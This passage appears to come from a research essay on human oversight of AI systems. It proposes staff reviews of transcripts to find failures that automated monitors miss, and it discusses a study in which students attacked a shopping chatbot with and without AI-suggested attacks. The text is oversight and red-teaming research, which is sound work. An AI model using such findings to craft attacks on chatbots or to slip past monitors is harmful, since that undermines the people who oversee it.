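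A company could run a trial with ten people instead of 1,000, having them read flagged and random transcripts for a month. Using its own staff would avoid most of the secrecy problem. The company could then count the important failures they found that its monitors had missed, and compare the cost with that of improving the monitors.

### What the tests measured

None of these studies tested whether people retained their understanding of failures, which would mean asking them later to explain or predict failures without help. The experiments with blurred images and softened text measured mood and accuracy, and the one with pleasant pictures measured stress, fatigue and distress. Dubois and colleagues measured how well a scanner's labels matched a person's, and Becker and colleagues measured how many targets people found. The proposal for paid readers has not been tested.

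The closest evidence comes from the students who attacked the shopping chatbot. When they wrote their own attacks, 12.9% succeeded in the session with AI help, compared with 4.4% in the session without it. Some said the suggestions had taught them how to think of new attacks, so they may have learned something they could use again. But they still had the AI's suggestions on the screen, the AI commented on their results, and the students who chose to write their own attacks may have been more skilled.

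A second session would show whether the AI's suggestions taught the students anything or only helped them during the first session. The researchers could bring the students back a month later, give them a new chatbot to attack without AI help, and ask them to predict which attacks would work before trying them. If those who had used the suggestions predicted better than those who had worked alone throughout, a developer could automate the writing of attacks with less worry about what its staff would lose. The same test would show whether people who submit the AI's reports unread remember anything about the failures in them.
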